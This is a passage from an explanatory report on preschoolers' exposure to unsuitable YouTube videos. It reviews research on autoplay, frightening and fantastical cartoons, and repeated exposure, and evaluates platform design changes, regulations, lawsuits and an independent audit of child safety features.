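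Neither survey included preschoolers, who may not connect a bad dream with a cartoon they watched that afternoon. Preschoolers were the age group at the centre of the Elsagate scandal, and almost everything known about their exposure comes from adults or from viewing records.

### Autoplay in the homes of preschoolers

Researchers can test parts of the viewing session experimentally. For *Coco's Videos* (2018), Alexis Hiniker of the University of Washington and colleagues built a video player for preschoolers and lent it to 24 families for three weeks. The child planned a playlist of YouTube videos, and each family tried three versions of the player, which differed in what happened when the list ended:

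- one left the child free to stop or choose more videos;
- one locked the child out;
- one automatically played more videos.

Every family used all three, so the researchers could compare each child's responses across them. This makes the sample of 24 more informative than it would otherwise be.

According to Hiniker's account for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, when the player simply stopped, children often put the tablet away themselves and told their parents what they would do next, even though they knew they could watch more. With autoplay, they watched for longer, were less likely to turn the device off themselves and more likely to need a parent to step in. Locking children out did not shorten viewing or reduce parents' interventions compared with the player that simply stopped.

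These results fit an earlier study, *Plan & Play*, in which 11 parent-child pairs planned device time together in a laboratory. The children made deliberate choices about what they would do. In *Coco's Videos*, autoplay seems to have made such choices harder to carry out.

The experiment is good evidence that autoplay prolongs viewing, at least over a few weeks in families willing to try a new app. It did not test whether the extra videos were less suitable than the ones the children had chosen. Even if they were equally suitable, longer viewing would raise the risk of seeing an unsuitable one. If autoplay turned five videos into seven, the expected number of unsuitable videos would rise by 40%. The increase would be larger if recommendations drifted from the child's first choice towards less suitable videos.

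An experiment with adults supports the same conclusion. UChicago CS News describes a study of 76 Netflix users in the United States, which found that those without autoplay watched less per day and had shorter sessions.

The Netflix result supports the general mechanism, but the study's participants were adults, some of whom valued autoplay as a convenience. Preschoolers have less self-control, which suggests a larger effect, but a parent may end the session anyway. The result therefore does not show how large the effect would be for a four-year-old.

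### Fast and fantastical cartoons

Other experiments have tested how cartoons affect children's concentration and self-control. Lillard and Peterson (2011), in *The Immediate Impact of Different Types of Television on Young Children's Executive Function*, randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to one of three nine-minute activities. Some watched part of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, a fast cartoon full of impossible events, some watched a slower, realistic cartoon about a boy, and the rest drew pictures.

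The children then had to solve a puzzle, touch their toes when told to touch their head, and wait for a snack. These short tasks test executive function, the skills people use to plan, remember instructions and resist impulses. The children who had watched the fast cartoon did worse than both other groups.

The experiment could not show whether speed or fantasy was responsible, because the fast cartoon had both. Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) tested the two separately in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function*. In one of its three experiments, 80 four-year-olds watched shows that were fast or slow, and fantastical or realistic. Only the fantastical shows lowered performance, whatever their pace. In another experiment, an educational show with fast, fantastical events had the same effect as an entertainment show.

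These studies are relevant to the videos children find on YouTube, where a horse may hatch from an egg and Spider-Man may marry Elsa. But they only measured a dip in self-control immediately after the video ended. Nobody tested the children again that evening or the next day, so the effect may have disappeared within minutes. Such a dip could make it harder for a child to stop watching or cope with a brother who grabs the tablet. It is not evidence of damage to the child's development, and many cartoons that parents and regulators consider suitable would have the same effect.

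### Frightening scenes

Experiments on fear have used milder material than the worst videos on YouTube. In *Effects of Fictional Media Depictions of Realistic Threats*, Cantor and Omdahl (1991) showed schoolchildren dramatised scenes of a fatal house fire or a drowning. These children then worried more about similar events than children who had seen harmless scenes of fire or water, and were less interested in related activities, such as learning to build a fire or to canoe. The experiment shows that fiction can change what children fear, but the researchers measured these reactions soon after the scenes, so it does not show how long the change lasts.

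Age affects what children find frightening. In an experiment published in 1985, Hoffner and Cantor showed children a story about an old woman who looked either kindly or like a witch and behaved either kindly or cruelly. Preschoolers judged her more by her appearance than older children did, and older children judged her more by what she did. So a small child may trust a counterfeit Peppa Pig for longer than an older child would, because it looks right.

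In Harrison and Cantor's *Tales From the Screen* (1999), 90% of 153 university students recalled a film or programme that had frightened them in childhood or adolescence, and about a quarter said they still felt some anxiety because of it. The study has no comparison group, and people remember the scenes that affected them most. It is some evidence that a single exposure can have lasting effects, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, since the students had watched many other programmes that they had forgotten.

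Brief exposure to a frightening video can upset a child immediately and cause worry or poor sleep afterwards, and for a minority the fear seems to persist. Most children probably recover without lasting harm, though no study has followed preschoolers after they came across a disturbing video on YouTube.

### Repeated exposure

Harm from repeated exposure is more plausible, but researchers usually have to study it by comparing children whose families already differ. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* followed Canadian children from preschool to the age of 15. Boys whose parents said they had watched violent television as preschoolers later reported behaving more aggressively and antisocially, but girls showed no such pattern. The researchers adjusted for many family differences, but unmeasured ones could still explain part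 of the link.

Research on screen time has the same difficulty. According to Children and Screens, an institute that publishes advice on children and digital media, a child's screen use at age two predicts self-regulation at three more strongly than screen use at three does. This could be because screens weaken self-control, or because parents give screens more often to toddlers who are already hard to calm. The finding also covers all screen use, which includes activities as different as a video call with a grandmother and an hour of horror games.

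The most direct experiment would randomly assign some preschoolers to watch disturbing videos and others to watch real cartoons, then follow both groups for a year. No ethics committee should approve it. The children could not give meaningful consent or gain anything from the videos, and the researchers would be exposing them to the harm they hoped to measure. Even if the parents agree, federal rules in the United States generally limit research that doesn't benefit the child to minimal risk, or slightly more in special circumstances.

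Such an experiment would also need thousands of children. Suppose 5% of preschoolers would develop a lasting sleep problem anyway, and the videos raised this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to frighten about 2,200 children and compare them with another 2,200. A smaller study would frighten fewer children but would probably miss the effect, so it would distress them without answering the question.

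Researchers can ethically help families reduce children's exposure to unsuitable content. In *Modifying Media Content for Preschool Children*, a trial with 565 parents of children aged three to five, Christakis, Garrison and colleagues (2013) helped a randomly chosen half replace violent programmes with educational and friendly ones, without trying to cut total screen time. After six months, the children in this group scored slightly better on a measure of social skills and behaviour, and the overall benefit had not noticeably shrunk after a year.

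This is the strongest evidence that the content of a preschooler's regular viewing matters, because families were chosen for help at random, regardless of background. But parents rated their own children's behaviour and knew whether they had received help, which may have made their ratings more favourable. The improvement could have come from the better programmes rather than from the absence of violent ones. The trial tested ordinary television and video, where parents could recognise a programme and replace it, so its results may not apply to a feed where software chooses the next video.

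## Design changes and the evidence for them

Platforms, legislators and campaigners have proposed changes to the pool of videos, the ranking, the interface, the payments to uploaders, the labels on AI-generated videos and the checks on who is watching. Researchers and companies have published measurements for only a few of these changes, and most cover viewing time or the supply of videos, not how often children come across unsuitable ones.

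Announcements of safety features are much easier to find than the tests needed to show whether those features work as announced. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024, an average of more than one a week.

### The pool: approved lists and human selection

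The surest way to keep a recommender system from showing a child a disturbing video is to exclude the video from the set it can choose from. In YouTube Kids, a parent can use the "Approved content only" setting to limit a child to content the parent has approved. A platform could also pay people to build one allowlist for all young children.

No published trial compares children with and without an allowlist. The case for allowlists rests on how they work. Children see only approved videos, so any errors are made by whoever approves them. TikTok's Kids Mode has a small, curated collection, but Figueira and colleagues still found songs with sexual or profane lyrics in it.

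The usual objection is the labour required. YouTube receives 20 million new videos a day, according to *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that compares the platforms' risk assessments for the European Union with internal documents from American lawsuits. If 1% of those videos were for children and averaged five minutes, watching each one once would take nearly 17,000 hours a day, or about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

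A fixed library takes far less work to check. Reviewers could watch 50,000 five-minute videos in about 4,200 hours, roughly a year's work for two or three people. A child who watched for an hour a day would need more than 11 years to watch them all. Although checking everything on YouTube by hand would take too much labour, that is a poor reason not to offer preschoolers a library that people have checked.

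The loss of useful videos is a more serious drawback. Selectors would probably start with well-known studios, so a small maker of Kyrgyz cartoons or films about Lego vending machines might never get in. A platform could reduce this loss by taking applications from small channels and hiring selectors who speak more languages, though this would cost more. Videos left out of the children's library would stay on the main site, so no one would be silenced.

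Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal presentation from 2017 in which YouTube aimed for its children's app to "become a daily tool" for all children under 13 worldwide. That aim gives YouTube a reason to prefer millions of automatically filtered videos to a small library, although the presentation does not discuss the choice. Chapman and Steinberg also cite the plaintiffs' claim that YouTube launched the app without consulting experts about possible risks.

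### The ranking: exclusion, penalties and less weight on engagement

A platform can use an estimate of suitability either to exclude every video above a certain risk before ranking, or to rank all the videos and lower the scores of the risky ones. The invented example below uses the penalty described earlier, in which the score is the expected minutes × (1 − λs), where *s* is the estimated chance that the video is unsuitable and *λ* is 0.8.

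| Video | Estimated chance of being unsuitable | Expected minutes per showing | Score after the penalty | Allowed if the limit is 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine episode | 0% | 0.24 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Ordinary imitation | 50% | 0.30 | 0.18 | No |
| Very engaging imitation | 50% | 0.60 | 0.36 | No |

The penalty pushes the ordinary imitation below the genuine episode, but the very engaging imitation still ranks first. Even the maximum penalty, with *λ* at 1, would leave it ahead with a score of 0.30. Enough engagement can make up for a high risk under a penalty, but not under exclusion. The drawback of exclusion is that it removes a genuine episode about a dentist if the software estimates its risk at 45%.

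British rules combine the two methods. Under Ofcom's Protection of Children Codes, in force since July 2025, services whose recommendations pose a medium or high risk to children should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make violent material less prominent. The Online Safety Act, on which the codes are based, includes realistic depictions of serious violence against fictional creatures in its definition of violent content. A gory imitation of Peppa Pig might therefore qualify, if a crude drawing counts as realistic.

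YouTube recommended fewer harmful eating disorder videos in the second of two tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate than in the first. This is the best outside evidence that its recommendations can improve, but both tests simulated 13-year-old users, and nobody has run a similar comparison for preschoolers.

YouTube says it already ranks children's videos partly by its quality principles. In 2024 and 2025, it introduced safeguards against recommending teenagers one video after another on sensitive topics. Chapman and Steinberg found no evidence in YouTube's EU risk assessment that its recommendation safeguards reduce harm. They also quote a 2024 internal YouTube strategy document that lists "low quality content recommendations" among the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on the site.

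Another change, **giving engagement less weight**, does not require the software to recognise unsuitable videos. The European Commission advises platforms to rely more on what minors explicitly tell them than on how minors behave, in guidelines it issued in July 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors as the act requires.

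The advice suits a 15-year-old who can press "not interested". For a four-year-old, a platform could use ratings from parents or reviewers instead. That seems sensible, though no platform has published a test of it on children's recommendations.

Some American states go further and restrict personalised feeds. Laws that California and New York passed in 2024 require platforms to get a parent's consent before offering minors feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour. A federal appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules for that state's law the same month, and the law takes effect only after those rules are complete.

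These laws would remove only some of the risk to small children, because Papadamou and colleagues' simulated toddler reached disturbing videos without any viewing history. The Tech Transparency Project's results suggest that a ban on using past behaviour would do more for children who often accept recommendations. Neither law helps much if YouTube identifies the viewer as the parent.

A feed that ignores past behaviour also has to order videos some other way, most obviously by popularity. A law against personalised feeds could therefore bring back some of the ranking by view count that YouTube gave up in 2012. This might be harmless or even helpful for toddlers, since the videos for under-fives in the viewing histories that Radesky and colleagues studied had far more views than the others. Small channels would find it harder to attract viewers.

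FPF's *Personalization and Youth Online* (2026) describes a wide split among lawmakers, whose approaches range from limiting single features to banning whole platforms. It attributes this split to the difficulty of weighing the benefits and risks of personalisation.

Technology companies also object on grounds of free expression. Their trade group NetChoice argues that choosing what to show is a form of speech, like a newspaper editor's choice of stories. In 2024 the US Supreme Court accepted this for feeds in which a platform applies its own content standards, but did not decide whether it holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. YouTube's claim to protection is therefore stronger where it ranks videos by quality than where it ranks them only by clicks.

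Supporters of the laws reply that every video stays available through search and subscriptions. That answer works well for a child who already knows what to look for, but less well for a lonely teenager who would never have searched for the channel that helped them.

### The interface: autoplay, suggestions and time limits

Autoplay is the design feature with the clearest measurements, some of them from YouTube. Chapman and Steinberg report that when YouTube launched autoplay in 2015, watch time rose by 8% on desktop and by 4% overall. Executives called it "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history".

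If removing autoplay reversed that gain, total viewing would fall by a little under 4%. Children would see about 4% fewer unsuitable videos if the mix of videos stayed the same. That is a small benefit, but the figure is an average over viewers of all ages. The *Coco's Videos* experiment suggests a larger effect on preschoolers, who often put the tablet away themselves when the player stopped.

In August 2021, YouTube announced that it would turn autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17, who could turn it back on. It also promised to add an autoplay option to YouTube Kids, off by default, followed a few months later by a parental lock on the setting, which is now available.

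The announcement came a few weeks before British regulators began to enforce the Children's Code, a set of data protection standards for services that children are likely to use. Under the code, services should turn profiling off by default for children unless they have a compelling reason not to. The timing suggests that regulation played a part, but YouTube did not mention the code.

The effect of the new default is unclear because YouTube has not published how many teenagers turned autoplay back on. According to the plaintiffs' filing that Chapman and Steinberg cite, staff described the autoplay switch as "very prominent" and "easy-to-understand", while the tools for limiting screen time were buried in the settings. A prominent switch helps parents who want autoplay off, but it also makes the default easy for teenagers to undo.

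The new default also doesn't apply to many of the youngest viewers, because a toddler who watches on a parent's ordinary account gets an adult's settings. In YouTube Kids, a parent who wants autoplay on only briefly has to remember to turn it off again.

The European Commission's guidelines recommend that platforms turn off autoplay by default for minors. In the United States, the Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to let minors limit features such as autoplay and opt out of personalised recommendations. The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2025.

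**Removing the suggestions** beside and below the player would go further than turning off autoplay. After a video, the child would see an empty screen or only a playlist that a parent had chosen. This would also remove lurid thumbnails, which children can see without playing anything. No published experiment has tested this change with children. It could backfire if children searched more, since some of the disturbing cartoons of 2017 ranked highly in search. A playlist avoids that problem, but someone has to prepare it.

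**Time limits** reduce exposure to good and bad videos alike. Their effect depends largely on whether the child can ignore them. YouTube's first timer for Shorts paused the video and showed a notice that viewers could easily dismiss, according to eMarketer's *YouTube Shorts’ screen time tracker reflects parental concerns about short-form video*. Children cannot dismiss the parental version.

YouTube also turns on reminders to take a break and go to bed for users under 18. Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal discussion of YouTube's goals for 2025 in which staff wrote, "We don’t know if our break and bedtime reminders ‘work’", and added that they had not looked into it very deeply. Yet YouTube had survey answers about lost sleep and records of viewing after midnight as early as 2019, so it could have compared users with and without the reminders.

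Tech Oversight's *YouTube* (2026) makes the harsher accusation that Google abandoned features meant to protect children's sleep because they offered too little return. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and chose its quotations from the court files to support that accusation. The remark about reminders needs less interpretation because it is a plain admission that nobody had checked.

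### What the lawsuits over YouTube's design have changed

The internal documents became public because thousands of families, schools and states have sued the platforms. The plaintiffs mostly object to features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which they say cause addiction, depression and other harm. Suing over design also helps them avoid Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

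In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of these cases to reach a verdict. The plaintiff was a young woman who started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury assigned 30% of the responsibility to YouTube and 70% to Meta. It awarded $6 million in damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). If the whole sum is split the same way, YouTube's share would be about $1.8 million.

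Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial on 9 June. MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment, which protects free speech, shielded the companies. YouTube appealed in July. According to Fortune (2026), one of its main arguments at the trial was that it is a video service and not social media.

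YouTube has since settled with a Florida teenager in June, a month before the second Los Angeles trial. The terms were undisclosed, according to The Next Web's *YouTube settles ahead of California’s second social-media addiction trial* (2026). In August, Judge Kuhl combined two more cases, against YouTube, Meta and Snapchat, for a joint trial in October, according to Daily Journal's *2 social media addiction plaintiffs will face platforms together* (2026).

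By late November, YouTube had agreed in principle to pay around $3 billion to thousands of American school districts, according to Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026). The deal includes additional safeguards for teenagers, which the article does not specify. It depends on a majority of the districts signing, which will probably take a few months. In August, Meta had agreed to pay as much as $18 billion to nearly all the US states and to limit teenagers' scrolling to two hours a day.

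These cases give the platforms a financial reason to change autoplay and scrolling, but the cases have so far done little to keep unsuitable videos from small children. The jury decided whether design choices had harmed one woman's mental health and did not consider whether YouTube recommends disturbing cartoons. The reported safeguards are for teenagers, so a platform could adopt all of them and still show a four-year-old a violent imitation of a children's cartoon within the first ten minutes.

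### Payment: making unsuitable videos less profitable

Payment rules are meant to discourage people from making unsuitable videos in the first place. They do not need to catch every such video to have an effect. In the earlier invented example, a disturbing cartoon earned 1.25 times as much watch time as a harmless one. Suppose revenue follows watch time and YouTube denies payment to a share *d* of disturbing cartoons and, by mistake, to a share *f* of harmless ones. The disturbing cartoons then earn less on average if

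1.25 × (1 − d) < 1 − f

If YouTube never wrongly denied payment to harmless cartoons, it would have to catch more than 20% of the disturbing ones. If it wrongly denied payment to 5% of harmless cartoons, it would have to catch more than 24%. Filters can probably do better than that. But the calculation doesn't include production costs, and an uploader who can generate a cartoon in minutes may still profit after losing a quarter of the revenue.

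The largest change to payments for children's videos came from the 2019 privacy settlement, not from an effort to discourage unsuitable videos. Under the settlement, YouTube stopped placing targeted advertisements on made-for-kids videos in January 2020. Targeted advertisements usually pay more than those chosen only to match the video, so the change reduced what makers of children's videos could earn, regardless of the videos' quality.

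In *COPPAcalypse?*, the economist Garrett Johnson and colleagues compared large American children's channels with other channels before and after the change. The children's channels cut their output by 13% and moved towards videos for other audiences, and their views fell by 22%. Production and viewing also became more concentrated among the biggest children's channels.

This is better evidence than exists for most of the other changes, but it gives little reason to expect that less advertising money will automatically lead to better videos. The study did not measure how many disturbing videos disappeared, and a careful maker with high costs may give up sooner than a cheap imitator. Protecting children's privacy, the rule's original purpose, is still a good justification for it.

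The rules of July 2026 target poor videos more directly. Pal (2026) reports in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps* that YouTube refined the terms of its Partner Program to exclude "inauthentic content" made with little effort in large quantities. According to McClure (2026) in *YouTube Explains Its AI Slop Policy*, YouTube still allows AI-generated videos if they follow a specific set of rules.

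YouTube had already taken stronger action against some channels. In January it closed 16 of them, with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. By comparison, Shorts alone averages more than 200 billion views a day, according to a YouTube figure cited by Chapman and Steinberg, or 4.7 billion about every 34 minutes.

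Constantin also reports a complaint from makers of "faceless" videos, in which no presenter appears on screen. They say YouTube's software now favours visible hosts and penalises their work as if it were AI-generated, although people make all of it. The complaint dates from June, so it concerns YouTube's earlier measures, not the July rules. But YouTube could easily make the same mistake under the new rules, and this matters for small children because nearly all cartoons are faceless.

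YouTube could limit this damage by telling creators why they lost payment and having a person review each appeal. It has not published how many creators lose payment by mistake, or whether the July rules have reduced the number of poor videos that children see. The rules are less than six months old, so there has been little time to measure their effect.

YouTube has also begun asking viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. Constantin notes doubts about whether the ratings are accurate and a suspicion that Google might use them to train its own video generators.

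### Labels and filters for AI-generated videos

In April 2026, Fairplay and its allies asked for labels that tell parents a video is AI-generated, a filter that hides such videos, and a ban on them in YouTube Kids. All three measures depend on YouTube knowing which videos are AI-generated.

YouTube can reliably identify some AI-generated videos. Google's video generator, Veo, puts a hidden watermark called SynthID into its output, and YouTube's risk assessment describes a label for videos made with Veo, according to Chapman and Steinberg. This does not cover videos from other companies' generators unless they carry a mark that YouTube can read. For videos without one, YouTube has to rely on detection software or on the uploader's honesty, and its disclosure rule exempts animation.

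A label alone can do little for a preschooler, who cannot read it and may well prefer the labelled video. It could help a parent, but only one who is looking at the screen. A filter that the parent sets once would be more useful. No platform has published a test of whether labels or filters change what small children watch.

AI generation is also a poor guide to whether a video is suitable. People made the violent Peppa Pig cartoons of 2017, so a perfect filter for AI-generated videos would have let them all through. It would also hide a gentle cartoon that a careful teacher made with AI's help. But many parents want to avoid meaningless mass-produced videos as well as frightening ones, and a filter could be a useful shortcut for that.

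The free-expression objection is strongest against a ban on the main site, because a ban would prevent creators from reaching families who don't object to AI. An optional filter would let each family decide, but its default setting would probably matter more than the label, because many parents never change default settings.

### Age checks and parental tools

Protections that apply only to children work only if the platform can tell that the viewer is a child. YouTube can ask for a birth date, check an identity document or estimate the viewer's age. Age estimation can identify some teenagers who gave a false birth date, but it does little to protect a toddler who is using a parent's account.

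The main objection to age checks is privacy. To identify children, a platform has to check adults too, and a database of identity documents or face scans would be valuable to thieves. Supporters answer that a platform needs to know only whether someone is above a certain age. The European Commission has designed an app that confirms this without giving the site a name or birth date. The app removes much of the privacy risk, but adults without suitable documents could still lose access to lawful videos.

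Australia has the strictest rule. Since December 2025, platforms including YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. *Most social media child safety features fail* (2026) cites several studies that found many children under 16 can still get access.

The rule may have mixed effects on children's exposure to unsuitable videos. It exempts YouTube Kids, which gives families a reason to use that app, with its smaller pool of videos. But it covers only accounts, so a child can still watch the main site signed out or on a parent's account. YouTube objected that parents would lose the supervised accounts that let them set limits.

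#### The test of 86 safety features

In mid-2026, the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint project of New York University and Northeastern University, published the first independent audit of the safety tools that Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube advertise for young users. According to the researchers' summary, *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (Social Science Research Council), they asked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it.

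Researchers tested 86 social media child safety features using accounts with the birth dates of minors and others with those of adults aged 25 or over. They used the child accounts normally at first, then tried to get around the protections. They used the adult accounts to try to contact children. Only 35 of the features passed. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* gives the breakdown.

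| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Worked and was within a child's reach | 35 |
| Broken, or very easy to get around | 34, of which 12 were also buried |
| Worked but was buried in the settings | 8 |
| Missing: researchers could not trigger it | 9 |

Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that 55% of the features tested on YouTube failed, which would be 12 of 22. A Northeastern University chart shows 10 failures for YouTube, but its four totals add up to 50 instead of 51, so 12 is probably right.

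YouTube's search restrictions passed. Its screen directing young users to sources of help failed, because a child could dismiss it and continue to the search results. YouTube replied that those results include only videos rated safe for the child's age. If so, a child who dismisses the screen may not be exposed to anything worse. The researchers also criticised the "snooze" option on reminders to take a break. Across the four platforms, only about a third of the tools against compulsive use passed.

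The companies disputed much of this. Snapchat said that in many of the tests, testers deliberately tried to bypass protections, which typical users would not do. Meta argued that some of the "missing" features had no reason to appear. Both objections have some merit. A feature that stops nine children in ten could still fail a test if a determined teenager can get past it, so the 59% failure rate does not measure the share of children left unprotected.

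The test is good evidence that advertised features often do not do what the companies promise. It is weaker evidence about preschoolers, because the researchers left out parental controls, which small children mostly depend on for protection. They also did not measure whether the features that passed reduced the number of unsuitable videos children saw.

One of the successes concerns younger children. Once TikTok has sent a child to Kids Mode, the app stops the child from trying again with an older birth date on the same device. Laura Edelson, who led the research, concluded that safe defaults work very well, and that for the youngest users, removing a risky service altogether also works, rather than adding safeguards to it. This fits the evidence on autoplay, where a default can help families that never open the settings.

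#### Whether parents use the tools

A more basic problem with parental controls is that parents may not know about them. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) was the background paper for a March 2026 legislative hearing on why safety controls for minors can fail. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal YouTube presentation from 2022 that put awareness of Family Link, Google's set of parental controls, at only 15% of parents, which limits how many families it can protect, however well it works.

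Awareness may have grown since then, because YouTube opened a family hub in its app, so parents no longer have to go through their Google account settings. YouTube responded to the 86-feature test by saying that 84% of parents who had used its supervised account tools felt confident that their child was in a safer environment. That figure leaves out parents who never found the tools, and it measures parents' confidence rather than what their children watched. YouTube's EU risk assessment gives no figures on how widely families use the tools. The company could publish how many children under 13 watch through each family mode and how often parents in each one report or block a video.
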